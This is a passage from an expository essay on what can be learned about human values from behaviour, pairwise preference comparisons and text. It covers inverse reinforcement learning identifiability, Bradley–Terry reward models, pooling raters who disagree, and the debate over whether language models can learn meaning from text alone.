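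Another idea is to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as what they decide. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. Calling is rational for both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, which is itself a hard problem in a human brain.

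### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, even though the proof applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. For example, when sales rise after a manipulative advertisement, we could conclude that buyers like the product or that the advertisement overrode their preferences. Both explanations fit all the sales data, and most people would choose between them based on their view of what manipulation is.

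Even a weak normative assumption can rule out many accounts of someone's behavior. For example, if people serve their goals more often than they frustrate them, the anti-rational account is wrong. But it is hard to find assumptions that are strong enough to identify someone's values without assuming in advance what those values are.

One way to rely less on such assumptions is to learn people's biases from tasks whose goals are known. If we know that a chess player wants to win, their blunders are evidence about their planner, which we can use to infer their goals in other tasks. This also rules out some of the degenerate accounts, because a person whose behaviour changes with their goal is not indifferent, and a player who wants to win and usually does is not anti-rational.

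In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tested a method that learns the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that the method had significant practical difficulties. Learning from known goals also has a problem in principle, because it assumes that someone knows the goals in the practice tasks and that the same biases operate where the goals are unknown. A planner that pursues every tested goal well and every untested one perversely would pass all the tests. People's mistakes at chess may also have little to do with their mistakes in choosing a career. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another approach, from a paper then under anonymous review, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. This approach assumes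 that people are not very far from noisy rationality.

### Which errors in the decision rule matter

Most methods avoid the problem of unknown planners by assuming one of the three standard decision rules. None of these rules describes people exactly, so it matters how wrong a rule can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each rule tolerates. They considered an observer who assumes one rule while the person follows another, and tested whether the inferred reward is still guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true reward, or to rank all policies in the same order.

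An observer who assumes optimal behaviour can't be sure of ordering all policies correctly if that assumption is wrong in any way. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be wrong about β, which sets how often the agent chooses well. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another, and the agent has β = 5. An observer who assumes β = 1 will infer a difference of 5 instead of 1. This error multiplies every reward by the same number, so the order of policies doesn't change. An observer who assumes a maximum-entropy agent can likewise be wrong about how much weight the agent gives to randomness. Any other kind of error could lead either of the last two observers to order some policies incorrectly.

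If the observer needs only the best policies, assuming the Boltzmann rule works for a much wider range of behavior. The person only has to take each action sometimes, and the best one most often, in every situation. Suppose fruit is better for someone by their own standards, but their willpower sometimes fails and they eat cake. If they eat cake 40% of the time, the observer will correctly infer that they prefer fruit, but if they eat it 60% of the time, the observer will wrongly infer that they prefer cake.

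The rules are far more fragile when the observer is wrong about the discount factor. Suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 0, or go by way of the gym. Going to the gym is worth −9, getting home after exercise is worth 11, and the discount factor is 0.9. The gym route is worth −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9, so the person should take it. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.89 might infer a reward of 890.9 for going to the gym and −1,000 for getting home from it, because 890.9 − 0.89 × 1,000 is also 0.9. But with the true discount factor, these rewards make the gym route worth 890.9 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −9.1, so an assistant that used them would advise against the gym. The observer can't detect the error from the person's choices, because the inferred rewards and the wrong discount factor together predict those choices perfectly.

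Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, we can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. Reward functions 0.5 apart are close to unrelated. The result doesn't apply where actions make no difference to what happens next, and like their results about new environments, it concerns the worst case. In the gym example, an observer who knew that going to the gym is worth −9 would infer a reward of about 11.1 for getting home, close to the true value of 11.

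The same theorem holds for mistakes about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate give the example of a walker on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to end directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function might give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another might give −1 for ending directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal outcome. Both average 1, so with matching values for steps in other directions, they lead to identical behaviour on this grid. An observer who doesn't realise the ground is slippery will think the walker likes going right. But if the second reward function is the true one, the walker would go left on firm ground.

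Skalse and Abate proved that under any rule in which choices vary smoothly with rewards, a tiny error in the observed choice frequencies can lead an observer to infer an almost opposite reward. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent. If someone picks cake over fruit 50.02% of the time, an observer who measures 49.98% will infer a slight preference for fruit instead of cake. Skalse and Abate point out that such weak preferences are unlikely, and that an observer could exclude them in advance.

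### Modelling known biases

All three standard rules assume that people discount the future by the same factor at each step. Psychological evidence suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, describes people better. Suppose a reward t days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + t. Eating cake at a party is worth 10 that evening, and refusing it is worth 16 the next day. A week before the party, the cake is worth 10/8 = 1.25 and refusing it is worth 16/9 = 1.78, so the person plans to refuse. At the party, the cake is worth 10 and refusing it is worth 16/2 = 8, so they eat it. With a constant discount factor, their preference would not change as the party approached.

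Evans and colleagues built this kind of bias into the inference in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Armstrong and Mindermann describe this line of work as looking for specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning, while also inferring the person's preferences. Other researchers have done something similar for attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues that give some evidence that this helps. Wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

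The method requires a correct list of biases, a correct formula for each, and a judgement about which behaviour to count as the bias. In the hyperbolic model, the person wanted the same things all week but failed to stick to the plan. Another model could say that the person's wants changed that evening, so eating the cake was no mistake. Both models fit the plan and the meal equally well.

### Beliefs and preferences

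Even someone who plans perfectly may act on a false belief. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices over time. Both fields model behaviour as depending on the person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action will lead to. Rawat and Rust point out that this leaves far more unknowns than observations. With 10 states and 3 actions, for example, a policy provides 20 independent numbers, while the unknowns are 30 rewards, 270 independent probabilities for the person's beliefs, and the discount factor.

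Suppose the value of eating cake is its taste, minus 4 if the cake is harmful. Ana rates the taste at 5 and is certain the cake is harmful, so eating it is worth 1 to her. Ben rates the taste at 1 and is certain it is harmless, so eating it is also worth 1 to him. They will choose cake over any alternative equally often. If both then read a convincing health warning, the cake is still worth 1 to Ana, but it is now worth −3 to Ben and he stops eating it.

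Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. If the cake really is harmful, an observer who does this will infer that Ben rates the taste at 5, and will wrongly predict that he'll ignore the warning. Rawat and Rust add that "model-free" methods, which learn directly from records of what followed each action without estimating the probabilities, implicitly rely on the same assumption.

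Models built on this assumption can still make good predictions. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin, who fitted such a model to the control group in a field experiment and used it to accurately predict how the treatment group's behaviour would change. But Rawat and Rust also say that these kinds of predictions rest on assumptions that are hard to verify.

If the reward is known, an observer can instead infer beliefs. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) did this for professional tennis players in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, placed some restrictions on the form the server's beliefs could take, and inferred what the server believes about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. They concluded that the players made suboptimal choices because their beliefs were distorted. Outside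 of games, the reward is usually what we want to find out. Rawat and Rust note that little work has been done on telling whether people choose badly because they can't work out the best action or because their beliefs are irrational.

Psychologists have models that infer beliefs and desires together, as people seem to do when they watch each other. Baker and colleagues, for instance, assume that the person being watched plans sensibly but may have false beliefs. This separates beliefs from desires only to the extent that the person does plan sensibly, without weakness of will.

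An observer who knows an agent's reward and the real effects of every action still can't work out everything the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) is about AI systems, but its argument covers any agent that acts on a model of the world. The paper assumes that the agent always takes the action it believes is best, that the observer sees how well each outcome serves the agent's goal, and that the agent is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watches it.

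Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the observed data, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level, whichever treatment they get. Under treatment A, 20% of all patients have this level and do well, compared with 40% under treatment B. If every patient took a second drug that set their blood pressure to this level, the success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% for A and from 40% to 100% for B, because nobody has observed how the other 60% would do at that level.

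Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit all the observations. Among patients who take the second drug, B succeeds for 80% and A for 20% in one model, while A succeeds for 80% and B for 40% in the other. An observer can't tell which model the system has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose. The observations do limit what the system could believe about B's success rate, from 40 percentage points below A's to 80 points above it. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible success rate is below the other's lowest. This is easier when the new condition was already common in the observed data.

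They also prove that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent believes its decisions are fair or harmful. For people, this would mean that we can't learn part of their moral outlook unless they say or write what they think.

### Watching someone learn

Some mistakes disappear as people learn what they like. A person who is new to films may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, and an observer who treats the early choices as preferences will be wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who finds out how rewarding each choice was after making it, and an observer who sees only the choices.

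What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns. A "no-regret" learner's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that their latest choice is best. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function from such a learner. For example, someone who has settled on thrillers may never show whether they find comedies almost as good or hate them.

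Alternatively, the learner may keep choosing with some randomness, following the Boltzmann rule, while their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer can then recover the rewards themselves from how often the learner makes each choice, provided the observer knows β and the sum of all the rewards, which fixes the zero point of the scale. The learner's early mistakes matter less as choices accumulate.

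Both results assume that experience teaches people what they really want. That is plausible for films, where the reward comes straight away, but less plausible for cake if the harm comes decades later and the person never connects it to the cake. The assumption may also fail for addiction. A gambler who bets more every month looks much like someone who is discovering a taste for thrillers, and an observer who uses either model would conclude that the gambler values gambling.

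## Proofs about learning preferences from comparisons

An observer can ask people which of two things they prefer, instead of inferring what they want from what they do. Developers collect large numbers of these judgements to tune language models. When Skalse and colleagues ranked data sources, they found that noisy comparisons left less ambiguity about a reward than behaviour did. But they assumed a single person with one reward function, and developers usually pool many people's answers.

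### From judgements to scores

In the usual procedure, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a model to imitate good answers, then show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Raters compare answers because people often find this much easier than writing an ideal one. In one example, the prompt was a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second.

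From many such judgements, the developers train a reward model, which is often a language model with its last layer replaced so that it gives a single score, r(x, y), to answer y to prompt x. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula for how scores lead to choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

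P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to two options. Raters therefore pick the better answer 73% of the time if its score is 1 higher, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher.

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. Scores of 3 and 1 fit the data as well as scores of −7 and −9, so the comparisons show that one answer is better than another but not whether either is good. This doesn't affect the choice of the best answer to a prompt, but it does matter for deciding whether to answer at all, unless a refusal was one of the options that raters compared.

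As with noisy behaviour, an observer can infer how strong a preference is only if they know how noisy the choices are. The standard method assumes that the noise is the same for every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise vary between prompts and shows that two-way choices then determine only the difference in scores divided by the noise. A strong preference on a confusing question can therefore produce the same pattern of choices as a weak preference on a clear one.

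Response times can add evidence about how strong a preference is, since people often answer faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this evidence. Because some people generally answer faster than others, it compares response times only within groups where a given speed should indicate the same strength of preference, such as the answers of a single rater. In tests with simulated raters, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data as the standard method to do equally well.

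### What the answers determine

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data without assuming that any score exists. For each prompt and each pair of answers that raters compare, the data determine the probability that one answer beats the other. If A beats B in three-quarters of their comparisons, this probability is 75%, whatever led to the raters' choices.

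A single score can reproduce these probabilities only if there is a positive number h for each answer such that the odds of A beating B are h(A)/h(B). The score is then the logarithm of h. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, they must be 4 to 1 that A beats C, so raters should prefer A to C 80% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no score fits. Circular preferences also rule out a score, for example if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time each.

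Developers can still fit a score in these cases. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the result is the score whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), with common pairs counting for more than rare ones. In the circular example, A, B and C all get the same score if every pair is equally common. But if raters almost never compare A with C, the fitted scores rank A above B and B above C, and imply that about 80% of raters would choose A over C, when in fact two-thirds would choose C. The learned ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected as well as on what people prefer.

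More data doesn't remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on simulated comparisons. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were wrong by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the comparisons came from a score and 6.6 points when no score could fit them.

A score can fit the comparisons perfectly and still not describe anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues proved that such a score always exists if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two sources. A developer could meet this condition by labelling one model's answers as winners and another's as losers, without any rater reading them. An answer's score would then be the logarithm of the first model's probability of giving it divided by the second's.

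### Pooling people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, its term for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the rater's passing mood and, if the developer pools judgements made under different instructions, the instructions the rater received.

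Fitting a Bradley–Terry score to pooled comparisons provably ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

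Suppose a prompt asks how to spend a free Saturday, and the possible answers are a hike, a museum and a football match. The raters form two groups, one with 60% of them and the other with 40%, and everyone always chooses the option they value more.

| Option | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hike | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
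| Museum | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Match | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The hike has the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the other options. But every rater prefers the museum to the match, and 40% prefer it to the hike, so the museum's Borda count is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, while the hike's is 0.6. The reward model therefore ranks the museum first and predicts that 58% of raters would choose it over the hike, although only 40% would. Without the match, which is nobody's first choice, the model would have ranked the hike first.

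No other way of fitting the same data can solve this in general. Suppose the 60% value the hike at 5 instead of 10. They still rank it first, so every comparison comes out as before, but the hike's average value falls to 3.0 and the museum becomes the best option on average. Because the comparisons are the same for both populations, any method that picks the right winner for one will pick the wrong winner for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons.

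A Bradley–Terry fit does recover that order in the special case where, roughly, people's departures from the average are independent and equally spread for every option. The example doesn't meet this condition because the two groups disagree far more about the hike than about the museum. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

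Averaging people's values requires a common scale, which comparisons can't provide, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that averaging could be dangerous if it caters to the people with the most extreme preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that the average reward is nevertheless the best target when a single model has to serve everyone, but finds that learning it requires extra information about the raters.

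Borda counts also give people a reason to lie. In the example, the 60% could say they prefer the match to the museum. The museum's count would fall to 0.4 and the match's would rise to 0.5, so the hike would win with 0.6. An observer who believed these answers would wrongly conclude that the majority prefers the match to the museum.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real data. They used a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the judgements of harm scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, while one trained on the pooled data did so for 25.1%.

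Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version, which was not given the raters' instructions, attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context in the pooled data, compared with 11% in the helpfulness data and 23% in the harm data. So pooled comparisons can contain signs of hidden context. However, this version assumes that the scores for each answer follow a bell curve, and a different assumption could change these percentages.

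### Why a third option helps

Developers might hope to discover the groups of raters from the comparisons. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study when this is possible. They assume that each answer has known features, such as its length, and that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights vary from person to person, and the aim is to learn their distribution across the population. They also assume unlimited raters, each of whom answers only one question.

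If each question offers two answers, the distribution of raters' weights can't be identified. Suppose length is the only feature, and short, medium and long answers score −1, 0 and 1 on it. Half of the raters have a weight of 2, so they prefer long answers, and the other half have a weight of −2. Given a medium and a long answer, the first half choose the long one 88% of the time and the second half 12%, which averages to 50%. Every other pair also splits evenly, because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. A population that didn't care about length would give the same results.

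The problem also arises with uneven splits. A population in which 70% of raters have a weight of 2 and 30% have a weight of −2 will answer every two-way question in the same proportions as one in which 40% have a weight of 2 and 60% have no preference. The developer can't tell from these answers whether 30% of people dislike long answers or nobody does.

The two populations vote differently when each rater chooses the best of all three answers. A rater with a weight of 2 picks the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. For a rater with a weight of −2, the percentages for long and short are swapped. The medium answer therefore gets only 12% of the votes in the evenly divided population, compared with 33% among indifferent raters. Opposite tastes cancel when raters choose between two answers, but when they choose among three, both groups rarely choose the medium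 one.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics, proved by Jeremy Fox and colleagues in 2012, which shows that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights. It has several conditions:

- Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more options.
- Very large weights are rare enough, as they are in most common distributions.
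- The answers vary along every feature, over a range that includes zero and the small values around it.
- The prompts and answers that a rater sees don't depend on the rater's weights.

A developer can meet the last condition by assigning questions at random, but not by collecting ratings from users who write their own prompts. The first condition is harder to meet, since nobody has a complete list of the features that matter to people. The result also depends heavily on the formula. In the example, a low vote for the medium answer is evidence of two camps only because the formula predicts how often each type of rater will choose it. Indifferent raters who avoided the middle option out of habit would produce the same low vote.

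Another solution is to ask each person to compare many pairs of answers. The logarithm of the odds that someone prefers one answer to another equals the person's weights multiplied by the differences in features, so enough varied comparisons determine all the weights. But this takes at least as many comparisons as there are features. Liu and colleagues report that a fairly small language model uses 4,096 features to represent a prompt and its answer, and GPT-3 uses 12,288. Few people would answer that many questions, and a precise estimate would take many more.

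Chidambaram and colleagues designed a test to show the benefit of giving raters a third option. They simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each rater answered one question. With two options per question, their method predicted the choices of the two opposite types with 52% and 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With three options, it reached 58% for both. Models trained with knowledge of each rater's type reached 76% and 77%, so the third option closed only a small part of the gap.

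### What a split vote can mean

These results assume that raters differ in lasting ways. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask whether comparisons can show that they do. Suppose raters split 50–50 between two answers. They may all be undecided and choose differently from one day to the next. Half may always choose one answer and half the other. Or they may have no preference and choose at random because the form requires a choice.

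Saravanan and colleagues represent a choice of the first answer as +1, a choice of the second as −1, and no preference as 0. If a rater has no preference but must choose, a fair coin decides. Each rater has an average response m, and a probability a of having no preference. Three numbers then describe the population's response to a question:

- μ is the average of m across raters. It is 0 for a 50–50 split and 0.4 for a 70–30 split.
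- τ is the variance of m across raters, and measures persistent disagreement. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if the population consists of two equal camps that never waver.
- α is the average of a, the share of responses in which the rater has no preference.

Single answers from anonymous raters determine μ, because a proportion (1 + μ)/2 of them choose the first answer. They don't determine the other two numbers, though they do limit them. A rater who has no preference with probability a can't have an average response further from zero than 1 − a. Since m lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its size, so m² is also at most 1 − a. Averaging over raters gives μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α, and therefore

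α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Saravanan and colleagues proved that every combination of τ and α within these limits is possible. At μ = 0.4, persistent disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. It is 0 if every rater chooses the first answer with 70% probability, and 0.84 if 70% of raters always choose it and the other 30% never do. It is 0.24 if 40% of raters always choose the first answer and the rest have no preference.

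A developer would want to respond to these cases differently. If the disagreement is noise, averaging the answers makes sense. If there are two camps, it may be better to give each its own version of the model. If people have no preference, the developer might need to ask a clearer question. But when two populations have the same μ, any test that uses only anonymous two-way answers to tell them apart will be wrong about one of them at least half the time, however many answers it uses.

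### Asking a different question

One solution is to ask each rater the same question twice. If the two answers are independent given the rater's type, their product averages m² for that rater and μ² + τ across the population, so subtracting μ² gives τ. Suppose μ = 0.4. If every rater chooses the first answer with probability 70%, they repeat their answers 58% of the time, so the product averages 0.16 and τ is 0. If the raters instead split into two camps and never change their answers, the product averages 1 and τ is 0.84.

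Asking raters the same question repeatedly can't distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference, since both may answer at random each time. Letting raters abstain can, because the proportion who abstain is α. But abstention alone doesn't distinguish people who waver from two fixed camps, because neither group abstains. The table shows how the three explanations of a 50–50 split differ when a developer both repeats the question and allows abstention.

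| Population | Choose the first answer when forced | Give the same answer twice when forced | Abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They created populations that called for each of the three responses but gave the same two-way answers. A rule that used only those answers did little better than chance at picking the right response. Only a rule that used both repetition and abstention reliably recovered all three. Because they generated the data from the constructions in their proofs, the tests check the mathematics and not whether real raters behave this way.

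Real raters may break the assumptions. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make passing moods look like lasting disagreement. Someone with no preference may always pick the answer on the left, so even μ would be wrong. Some raters may abstain to save effort, which would make α too high.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) provides some evidence about how consistently raters repeat their judgments, although they judged how similar two texts were, not which was better. Raters scored pairs of texts on a five-point scale and later rescored some pairs in reverse order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Agreement between raters was much weaker, at 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been persistent.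 But as Saravanan and colleagues point out, persistent differences are not necessarily differences in values, because raters may consistently interpret the task in different ways.

An abstention is ambiguous too, because the rater may think the two answers are equally good, or that each is better in a way that can't be weighed against the other. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, give raters separate labels for these cases, "indifferent" and "incomparable". A passenger might find a fast, risky drive incomparable with a slow, safe one, and saying so would show that speed and safety conflict for them. Developers often throw such responses away. Drago and colleagues use them to infer several rewards for each option instead of one, although they assume the number of objectives is known in advance.

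Asking a different question resolves the ambiguity in all these cases. A million more forced choices would only measure the same split more precisely, as with the letters about felling the wood. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the problem to designing a ballot, including its instructions and the answers it shows. A developer who is still collecting ratings can change both. Nobody can do that for existing text, but the people who wrote it weren't limited to two answers, and some wrote that they couldn't decide or had changed their minds.

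## What a body of text can determine in principle

Existing text records doubts, feelings and reasons that neither actions nor forced choices show. But a model trained only on text has no access to the things the words refer to. If it can't infer what people mean by "pain" or "fair", it can't infer how much they care about pain or fairness.

### The octopus argument and its critics

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the things outside language that speakers use them to convey.

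In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, and then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can only send back a stock phrase such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it can't connect the words to sticks or bears.

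Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on how much text there is. They hold that messages are a "projection" of what the speakers intend, and that nobody can reconstruct the intentions from the messages alone. They accept that the octopus learns an incomplete reflection of meaning, such as which words are similar. Their bear example is less convincing now that language models readily suggest ways to fend off a bear, although people have written a lot about bears and the octopus overheard only two islanders.

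The main reply is that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that "justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to its referent. A postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, would still be a stamp if people bought it to have a letter delivered. On this view, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts, and what the word refers to is an optional part of that role.

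Piantadosi and Hill also call text a projection, so the disagreement is about whether a reader can recover what was projected. They cite a result from physics in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of only one. This can work if the hidden parts of the system affect the recorded one. Nobody could work out the motion of one pendulum from the swings of another that it never touches, and nobody could recover from text a concern that never affected anyone's writing. Piantadosi and Hill concede that language models still lack some of what people know about meaning, including the goals and desires behind people's words.

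*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply, from Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and when a model trained on that community's writing uses the name, it might refer to the galaxy too. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that researchers should settle the question by studying how models work inside.

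If Bender and Koller are right, a reader of text alone would not learn what "pain" or "fair" means. It might learn that "pain" often appears near "relief", and "fair" near "deserve", but not which feelings or ways of treating people the words refer to. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, "fair" is easier to learn from text than "pain", because much of its meaning lies in its links to ideas such as agreement, cheating and what people deserve, and people argue about those links in writing.

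Text connects pain to its causes and to what people would give up to avoid it, but pain is also a feeling. Harnad (2025) argues in *Language writ large* that learning words through other words depends on learning words through the senses and action. A reader who had never felt pain might still learn how much people will pay for relief, which is a large part of what an observer of their values needs. Lacking the feeling would matter more for a new kind of pain that nobody had yet described.

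### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied part of this dispute mathematically. They start with the tests that programmers write, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 just after x is set to 3. Programmers expect their tests to pass, so the tests are clues to what the code means. Ordinary sentences can provide similar clues, as when someone writes that this cat is the one Mary owns.

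In this setup, a learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the text before and after them. The result is always correct, so the learner has better evidence than any real corpus would provide. It can make a finite number of checks for each expression and must then produce a representation of it. The learner "emulates" the meaning if these representations are enough to determine, in every context, whether two expressions have the same value.

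Emulation is possible if each expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense, as in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and represents an expression by the first string that equals it. It therefore represents both "2+2" and "3+1" by "4". It has learned that the two are equal, but not what four is.

If an expression's value can change with its context, emulation is sometimes impossible. The proof uses short programs that check whether a number n is below a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to work out whether this check is equivalent to "true". Suppose M is infinite and the learner asks about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000. The check is true each time, but it would also be true each time if M were 1,000,001, and then it would be false for every n from 1,000,001 up. Wherever the learner stops,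 some finite M fits all the answers, so it can't rule out a limit. Values may have hidden limits like this. Someone may write that they would put up with an hour's or a week's trouble to keep a promise, without revealing whether any amount of trouble would make them break it.

This is a weaker kind of impossibility than observational equivalence. Any two values of M give different answers for some n, so unlimited data would identify M, even though the learner could never be sure it had seen enough. Merrill and colleagues also note that if n has an upper bound, the learner can quickly find any M within that bound by repeatedly halving the range. Their definition of emulation allows no errors, a stricter standard than anyone applies to human readers. They don't claim to prove anything about natural languages, but they expect these to be harder than code, partly because the meaning of a word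 like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

### Clues in what people choose to say

What writers choose to say next also reveals meaning. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove that these choices can be used to work out which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is.

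In the simplest model, writers choose at random at each step between stopping and writing any one of the sentences they believe. Suppose equal numbers of writers have no cats, one cat and two cats, and the only sentences are "I have two cats" and "I have a cat". Writers with two cats have three options at each step, so one in nine of them writes "I have two cats" followed by "I have a cat", and one in nine writes "I have two cats" twice. No other writers produce either text, so the two are equally common. In this model, a sentence followed by a second one is as common as the first sentence repeated exactly when the first entails the second. "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats", and "I have a cat" twice is more common than "I have a cat" followed by "I have two cats" because writers with one cat also produce the repeated sentence.

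A more realistic model draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as is needed and no more. The paper's "Gricean" writers balance how informative a sentence is against how long it is. If one sentence implies another, adding the second after the first is as redundant as stating the second twice, and a slightly longer equation can detect the implication from how often each text occurs. Estimating those frequencies by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, and about 10 million times as many for ten-word sentences.

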